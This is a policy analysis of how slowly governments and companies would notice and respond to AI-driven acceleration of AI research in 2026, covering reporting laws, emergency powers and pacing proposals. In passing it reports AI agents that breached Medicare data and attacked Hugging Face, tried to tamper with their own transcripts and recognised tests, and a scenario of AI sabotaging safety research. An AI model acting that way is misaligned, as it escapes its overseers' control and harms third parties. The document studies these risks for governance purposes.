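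High-level contact did not make up for the lack of a reporting channel. Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's story. To warn a government about an acceleration, a company would need to know which office to call, and that office would need staff who could tell a serious notice from a routine one.

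These delays could be measured only for incidents that someone eventually found. Incidents that nobody has found are missing from the comparison, so the known cases probably make detection look faster than it is.

### Why an acceleration would take longer to show

The Medicare breach left a record as soon as it happened. Faster research also leaves many records, but no single one shows when the pace doubled. To work that out, an analyst has to compare several models over time, and each must first be built and tested.

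Testing alone takes weeks. METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown by a quarter to a half in that time.

The result also reached the limit of what METR's tests can measure. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at no less than 16 hours, and considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. It might therefore be unable to distinguish a model with a 30-hour horizon from one with a 300-hour horizon. To raise the limit, METR would need tasks that take skilled people days or weeks, and timing people on those tasks would take at least as long. Until then, publishing results faster would not help, because this measure would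 not show the acceleration.

Governments would probably also take longer to believe that research had accelerated than to believe that an agent incident had happened. Australian testers could check for themselves that the vulnerability existed, whereas METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up depended heavily on how METR analysed the data. The company might notice an acceleration sooner than a stray agent, because it has commercial reasons to watch its own progress, but it would also have commercial reasons not to disclose what it found.

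### Indicators that a company could report

Companies could collect some of the evidence continuously instead of waiting for a new model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people still oversee it.

| Source of data | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the computation needed for a given performance |
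| Surveys | Staff views on productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents of AI subverting research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

They single out four measures for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the uses of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. A company can get the last two largely from its own accounts. If AI labour replaces human labour, more computing power should go to running AI systems inside the company, and less of the budget should go to salaries. But larger training runs would also raise computing's share of spending, so officials would need both figures to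 tell the two causes apart.

The other two depend more on judgement. To protect their reputations, researchers may understate AI's part in important decisions. Counts of subversion incidents can be far too low because AI systems might try to evade detection and a company can overlook even incidents in its own records. If OpenAI had sent Australia monthly incident counts, those counts would not have included the Medicare breach until August.

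The most direct measure of pace is how much the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that this measure doesn't separate the effect of automated research from other causes, such as larger training runs, and they leave it out of the four measures they list for governments. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues do recommend that companies report the pace of progress, along with the share of research contributions that AI produces. That share is similar to what Anthropic's automation index is meant to measure.

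Companies could protect trade secrets by reporting industry-wide totals, but these could hide a speedup at a single company, which is the event a government most needs to see. If one of five companies of equal size doubled its pace and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 20%.

Nobody has settled how high these numbers should go before anyone acts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the March proposal sets no clear limit, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what values of its published automation metrics would trigger restrictions. The companies base their formal thresholds on capability and overall pace instead. Officials could therefore receive an indicator on time and still spend months arguing about what it meant.

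### Which delays each remedy would shorten

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Chan and colleagues compare them to the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. In the Medicare case, an evaluator who reported directly to a government could have eliminated most of the 29 days between OpenAI finding out and Australia finding out. The evaluator might also have shortened the 12 days, because they would have seen the records.

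The first 54 days would have been harder to shorten. OpenAI's own staff had the data but found the breach only after a large search. The company later spent more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records for such incidents. An evaluator without that kind of budget, or the power to order a search, would probably have missed the breach as well. An evaluator's terms of access may also require it to accept redactions, as METR did at Anthropic.

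Standard reporting mainly shortens the time until outsiders hear about incidents. It can also help a company notice them, because the company must collect a number before reporting it, and shared definitions leave less to dispute afterwards. OpenAI introduced a voluntary version on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company admits in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that, until then, it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report.

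Under the new framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets no deadline for the cases a government would most want to hear about, and a statutory deadline would have to cover them.

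Whistleblowing can help only after somebody inside the company knows about an incident. A whistleblower could have told Australia up to 29 days sooner, but could not have shortened the 54 days before anyone at the company knew. An employee who cannot bring records may also be less credible than the company. OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag an incident, but the company's own teams decide whether to publish it.

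In the 17-month calculation, research takes 7.6 months to go from double to ten times its original pace. If the hypothetical government took 95 days, about 3.1 months, to detect the doubling, 4.5 of those months would remain, and research would already be running at almost three times its original pace. Because the government takes nine months to respond, it would act 4.5 months after the tenfold point. Even if it had learned of the doubling on the day it happened, it would have acted 1.4 months after that point.

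## AI laws and executive action in 2025 and 2026: how long governments took to act

The hypothetical government's nine-month response time is invented, and it looks optimistic compared with recent AI laws. The fastest law below imposed its first duties 11 months after it was proposed, and the European Union needed more than five years before it could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Executive action in 2026 was much quicker, but it gave governments little power over research inside AI companies.

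### From proposal to effect

The three US state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place most duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The times in the table start from the first version of each measure.

| Measure | Proposed | Signed | In effect | Days from proposal to signing | Days from signing to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 265 | 94 |
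| New York, RAISE Act | 5 Mar 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | 289 | 378 |
| Illinois, SB 315: first duties | 3 Feb 2026 | 6 Jul 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 153 | 179 |
| Illinois, SB 315: safety frameworks and audits | 3 Feb 2026 | 6 Jul 2026 | 1 Jan 2028 | 153 | 544 |
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 1,149 | 415 |
| EU AI Act: power to enforce those duties | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 1,149 | 780 |

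California took just under 12 months to bring SB 53 into effect, but the bill was the state's second attempt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to design a replacement. Lawmakers had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, so almost 23 months passed between the state's first proposal and a law taking effect.

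In New York, most of the delay came after the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it 190 days later. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor had until the end of the year to decide and could negotiate changes with lawmakers in the meantime. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). By then, the text closely followed California's law, which had been in force for almost three months.

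Illinois moved faster because it could reuse existing text. An AI safety bill filed in February stalled in committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, 2026). In May, its sponsor put a new version into SB 315, which until then had proposed technical changes to a law on predatory loans. Both houses passed the amended bill 18 days later. The House vote was 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

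The most demanding parts of the Illinois law will take effect much later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to have a safety framework and an annual outside audit begin only in 2028, 23 months after the first bill. A legislature in a hurry can pass a bill in 18 days, but few people have the skills to do these audits, and training more takes longer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have postponed mandatory audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

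The EU figures partly reflect an early start. The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The duties began to apply about 26 months after the European Parliament voted for such rules in June 2023. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and sent its first binding requests for information within weeks, in August 2026.

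These intervals would use up most of the lead times calculated earlier. If the hypothetical government kept its five-month detection lag, counted from full automation, and legislated at California's pace, its law would take effect at about the time software progress reached ten times today's pace in the 17-month calculation. At New York's pace, the law would take effect almost ten months after that point. The first result in either case would be documents rather than slower automation, because none of the state laws limits how fast a company may automate its research.

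Legislatures might act faster in an emergency than they did here, because lawmakers chose most of these start dates to give companies time to prepare, and nobody treated the bills as emergency measures. An emergency would not remove every source of delay, though. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. A dispute about who may regulate AI companies could alone delay a response by months.

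### What fast executive action could compel

Trump was still rejecting AI guardrails in mid-September 2026, but on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. This was 71 days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Companies can adopt these measures long before Illinois starts requiring audits. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could leave if it found the terms too burdensome.

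Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). A government that learned of an acceleration would at least know whom to call, which the Australian case showed can matter. However, the channel cannot oblige either government to call, and it gives neither any authority over the other's companies. It could therefore help one government learn of an acceleration sooner, but only after the other had found out by other means.

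Texas's pause on data centre grid approvals has more practical force because a developer without approval cannot draw grid power for a new site, whether or not it agrees with the policy. But the pause does not affect the chips that companies already run, so it would not stop a software intelligence explosion. It is better suited to slowing the loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips.

In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Having an official in charge could shorten later arguments over who should respond. But when Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, the accord, the channel and the Texas pause gave no one the power to order a change in the company's research.

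### Reporting deadlines and research inside companies

The state laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and so does the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | When the clock starts | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company discovers the incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | The company has reason to believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
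| EU code of practice | The company becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If the Medicare breach had counted as a reportable incident, a 15-day reporting limit would have cut 14 days from the 29 that OpenAI took to tell Australia, and a 72-hour limit would have cut 26. Neither would have shortened the preceding 54 days, because the limits apply only from when the company notices the incident.

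A faster pace of research would not start the clock at all. In the text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
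- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same list of reportable incidents. If AI took over all of a company's research and everything worked as intended, the company would have no incident to report in any of the three states. The EU code's categories also depend on a breach or serious harm.

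The fourth item comes closest. Chan and colleagues note that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and similar behaviour by AI agents doing research inside a company might qualify. The item excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and it applies only if someone judges that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Even then, the report would describe a failure of control and would not have to include the speed of the company's research.

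Regular summaries are a more promising source. All three states require large developers to send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. A California developer may choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while a New York developer needs the agreement of the state's office. But none of the laws requires the summary to include the pace of progress or the share of research that AI does. The rise from five to ten times today's pace in the 17-month calculation could also happen entirely between two summaries.

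The rules are also least precise about internal use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined the EU rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They found that the two state laws expect a company to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. If staff use a model a little more each week, there may never be an obvious point at which the review is due.

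Their second concern is that internal models keep changing after an assessment. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities could be very different, yet the company may have nothing to disclose if it treats each change as minor. The EU code ties new assessments to changes in capability instead of fixed dates, which should work better when progress speeds up, but the company still decides which changes are material.

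EU law probably covers a company's internal use of AI. Kwon and Casper argue that a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use, and that the exemption for scientific research should not cover research aimed at better commercial models. Nobody has tested this reading. The code requires a detailed model report only when a company places a model on the market, so for a model used only internally, regulators would mostly see a general description of safety procedures.

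The Commission's binding requests could fill that gap, but officials have to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information about a company's internal systems to justify demanding that information. New York solves part of this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement with their names, owners and contacts, but the statement doesn't list the models they use internally.

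The laws can apply indirectly to research automation through the companies' own safety frameworks. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a framework sets a threshold for automated research and promises a response, breaking that promise could violate state law. This gives some legal weight to determinations like Anthropic's in November. But the company still writes the threshold, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

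An acceleration could also make the 10^26 threshold obsolete. If software efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about a third as many next year. If ten years of that progress happened in one year, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 59,000 (3^10). The largest companies would probably remain covered because they would keep training larger models, but a smaller developer could build a system as capable as today's best without falling under these laws. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions once a year, which would be too slow at that pace.

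### Powers prepared in advance

The main proposed remedy for slow legislation is to pass the necessary powers in advance and activate them once evidence shows they are needed. Chan and colleagues suggest several such powers. Governments could work with data centre operators on ways to pause specific AI research workloads. They could make continued development conditional on adequate safeguards, or limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Officials would also write emergency plans and rehearse them in war games.

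Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a useful model of such delegated authority. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the government can make temporary regulations without waiting for Parliament to pass a bill. The regulations can take effect the same day. If the usual formal procedure would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone.

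Under the Act, the government can use this power only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. The regulations must be necessary, urgent and proportionate, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to deal with the emergency. They lapse seven days after the government lays them before Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although the government can then make new ones. The regulations cannot ban strikes, introduce conscription or amend the Human Rights Act, and people can challenge them in court.

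Britain did not use the Act against Covid. Parliament instead passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. That speed was possible partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. Illinois's 18-day timeline also depended on text that lawmakers could reuse. These cases are clearer evidence for drafting legislation in advance than for any particular emergency mechanism.

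The United States has used an existing legal power on AI companies before. On 30 October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests. He gave officials 90 days to put the requirement in place, about a quarter of the time California needed for SB 53, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

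The British definition of an emergency would fit an AI acceleration badly, because no one has been hurt when a company's rate of progress doubles, and lawyers could argue for weeks about whether serious damage was "about to" occur. A law for this purpose would need its own trigger, such as an independent finding that the pace had doubled, and a short list of orders officials could then issue. Under the 17-month calculation, a government that took 3.1 months to detect the doubling and one month to put an order into effect would have about 3.5 months left before progress reached the tenfold pace. If it had to pass a law at California's speed instead, it would act more than seven months after progress reached that pace.

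A power that works this quickly is easy to misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. It would help to require the same order for all companies above the trigger, a vote in the legislature within a week, and automatic expiry. Expiry is a weak safeguard if the executive alone can renew the measure. American presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The British rule is stronger because Parliament must approve each new set of regulations, although a majority that supports the government could keep approving them.

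These safeguards limit the damage from a false alarm, but they would not make the trigger work. Determining that progress had doubled would require data that the current reporting rules don't cover. An order to pause research would require a way to distinguish research in data centres from the models serving customers, and a way to check that the research has stopped.

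## The 2026 dispute over pacing: how competition and announced thresholds change lead time

The lead times calculated so far don't account for how AI companies change the pace of research. Companies decide how much computing power research gets and how soon to use a new model for it, based partly on what their rivals are doing. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed several models for safety reasons, and the heads of both companies called for the industry to slow down. A company that slows down alone can gain little more time than its lead over its competitors, which is usually a few months.

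### How competition shortens lead time

The most direct way for a company to speed up research is to reassign chips that serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that spends 64% of its computing power on making its models more capable and 19% on serving customers. Moving all of the customers' share to research would increase research computing by only 30%. A company that split its chips evenly between the two could double its research computing, so the companies that use the largest share of their computing power to serve customers have the most room for a sudden increase.

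A company can also deploy a model before it finishes testing. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI released its Astra model even though safety testers had told the company that they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because Astra could recognise a test about half the time. That release was public, but when a company starts using an untested model for its own research, outsiders may not know that the model exists.

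Voluntary delays are the easiest to drop. Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company removed that commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rodriguez points out a similar exception in OpenAI's 2025 framework, under which OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Under such rules, companies are least likely to pause when the race is close.

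Theft can suddenly shrink a leading company's advantage. In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the leading American company's model weights in early 2027 and is only a few months behind when the company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research. The slowdown is therefore short, even in the happier of the two endings. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says he and his co-authors tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic.

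### A model of caution in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how cautious teams would be when competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

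A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the other teams. At e = 0 it is indifferent to which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so it expects to gain ε × s × e/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

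s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Teams are therefore less cautious when they have more rivals or feel more enmity toward them. Larger differences in capability make teams more cautious, because skimping on safety then seldom changes who wins.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 1, so that the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

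| Number of teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity. At maximum enmity, the leader therefore uses its whole lead for caution and no more, and it reduces its precautions when it learns that a rival is catching up.

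This result complicates the case for public disclosure. When OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Confidential reports to a government would shorten the detection lag without revealing to rivals how close they are.

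The percentages assume that each team chooses its safety level once, that precautions only ever slow a team down, and that only the winner can cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. A team can do harm without winning, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Precautions can also help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that many people joined Anthropic because of particular safety practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices after hearing why candidates had chosen not to join them. The model also leaves out governments and binding agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could help when a race is especially dangerous.

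### The calls for pacing

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the letter. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan say they think the letter also implies that the companies are close to fully automating their research and that doing so would be seriously risky.

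So many people could agree partly because "pacing" had no settled meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that supporters claim benefits that might not appear, while opponents attack proposals nobody has made. He expects governments to try some form of pacing soon and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He argued that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

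Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A global slowdown would need the cooperation of both governments, and both treated the proposal as a competitive move.

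### What the delays of 2026 added

The companies also held back some of their own work.

| Start (2026) | Company | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Claude Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before deployment | About two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | No announced end by 1 December |
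| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with no new date |
| November | Anthropic | The first training stage of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI began a pause in September after security failures, and Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that it was still unclear at the start of December whether the pause had ended. The company's largest planned training run had restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* still reported it as on hold in mid-September. Anthropic's November delay was precautionary, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, and the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

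Delaying one training run by six weeks adds less than six weeks of lead time, because research continues while the run is on hold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that Anthropic's delay would push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low.

Waiting before each new model may help build the next one has a larger effect, because it interrupts the feedback loop itself.

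| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommends for everyone | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Even so, a two-week rule that attracted less attention than the six-week delay could add several times as much warning.

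The delays are also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Safety and security work is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The post accepts that the company probably postponed something, because it had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

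### How much time a leader can give up

Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading American AI companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed ones by about four months.

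Suppose a company leads by four months and its rivals continue at full speed. If it stops, they catch up in four months. If it works at half speed, they catch up in eight, by which time it has made four months' less progress than it would have at full speed. Either way, the company has delayed the endpoint by four months when a rival catches up and starts to determine when it arrives.

Those four months would still matter to the hypothetical government, which acts a month too late in the AI 2027 forecast. If the leader gave up its whole lead between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, the government would have 13 + 4 − 14 = 3 months of usable lead time. With a one-year extension, the shorter of the two Amodei hopes for, it would have 11 months.

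A four-month lead may overstate or understate how long a company can delay without losing its lead. Epoch AI compares public models, so a company with a much better model in-house may be further ahead than it appears. However, Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests that delay does shorten a lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding the model back for four months had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

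Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to train on and worse algorithms to steal. If the leader slowed to half speed and this slowed its rivals to three quarters of theirs, the rivals would need 16 months to close a four-month gap. The endpoint would then move back by eight months, compared with four if the rivals kept working at full speed. Nobody has measured how strongly rivals depend on copying, so the extra delay could be anywhere from zero to much longer than in this example.

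An acceleration would make a company lose more progress by waiting, at the point when a government most needed it to wait. At five times the old pace, a four-month lead contains 20 months of progress at the old pace, and the company would give up more than a month of that progress with every week it waited.

The slowdown of one or two years that Amodei hopes for is therefore longer than any American company could manage alone. If every American company took part, the limit would be the country's lead over China, which is six to 12 months. Amodei wants to widen that lead with controls on chip exports and better protection against theft and copying. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he considers an agreement with China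 necessary.

### How companies might respond to a known threshold

A company that knows what will trigger a restriction can also prepare for it, perhaps by hurrying to finish before the rule applies. Under the American state laws, the relevant duties began between 94 and 544 days after signature. With a three-month cycle, a company could complete one new generation of models in the shortest of those periods and almost six in the longest. If it also moved chips from customers to research, announcing a threshold would bring the acceleration forward.

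Export controls offer some precedents. In 2023, the Dutch government announced licence requirements for advanced chipmaking machines months before they took full effect. China's share of machine sales at the Dutch manufacturer ASML rose from 8% in the first quarter of that year to 46% in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. Stockpiling explains only part of the increase, since ASML was also filling a backlog of older Chinese orders. The parallel with AI is close in one respect, because a model that finishes training before the deadline remains useful afterwards, as does a machine delivered before it.

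A company might also stay just below an announced threshold. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the processing power of its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The US government took a year to rewrite the rule to cover the A800.

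A limit based on perplexity could have the same weakness. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning, which perplexity doesn't measure. OpenAI could have made that progress without crossing a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score. A threshold based on full automation would be even easier to avoid, since a company could keep a few people to approve the AI's work.

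Underreporting takes less effort than either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework to satisfy California's law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one. This shows how a company can meet a legal duty without telling officials the rules it actually works by, though keeping two documents is not evidence of deception.

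An announced threshold can also lengthen lead time if it lets rivals slow down together. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI argues for common standards on these grounds and says its September pause hurt it competitively. A company that expects its rivals to stop at the same point loses less by stopping there itself. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI made the same promise within a day, so public commitments can spread quickly, at least when companies give up little by making them.

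A limit on capability would be much more burdensome, and so far it is only a suggestion. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no public response from other laboratories. Pachocki had not proposed a value or date for the first limit, although he expects AI to set off a wave of fundamental advances in training as early as 2027.

### Secret lines, several lines and no line

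A secret threshold would prevent a company from stopping just short of it. The US tax authority similarly keeps its formula for selecting returns to audit confidential. But rivals can't agree to slow down at a threshold they don't know, and a government that never publishes the threshold could move it to suit a favoured company. A compromise would be to publish the kinds of evidence that count and the response they trigger, and show the exact values only to an independent court or auditor.

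Using several thresholds makes it harder to stay below all of them. A company that kept its models' perplexity steady could still trigger a response through its research output or overall pace. But more thresholds also produce more false alarms, because each test adds another chance of error. If three independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14%.

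Retroactive coverage removes much of the reward for hurrying to train models before a law takes effect. A law could apply to every model trained after the day it was proposed, much as governments sometimes apply a tax change from the day they announced it. Punishing a company for training that was legal at the time would be unfair and, under American criminal law, unconstitutional. Requiring safeguards before the company continues using such a model is easier to defend. However, researchers would keep whatever they had learned in the rush.

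All of these depend on verification, which has proved harder than the September promises suggested. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access employees have, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

Computing power may be easier to audit than capability. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that capability research use no more than 15% of each company's computing power. Their example company would have to cut that research by more than three quarters, but could use the freed chips for customers and safety work. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They expect that delay to be too short on its own and want governments to use it to build something more durable.

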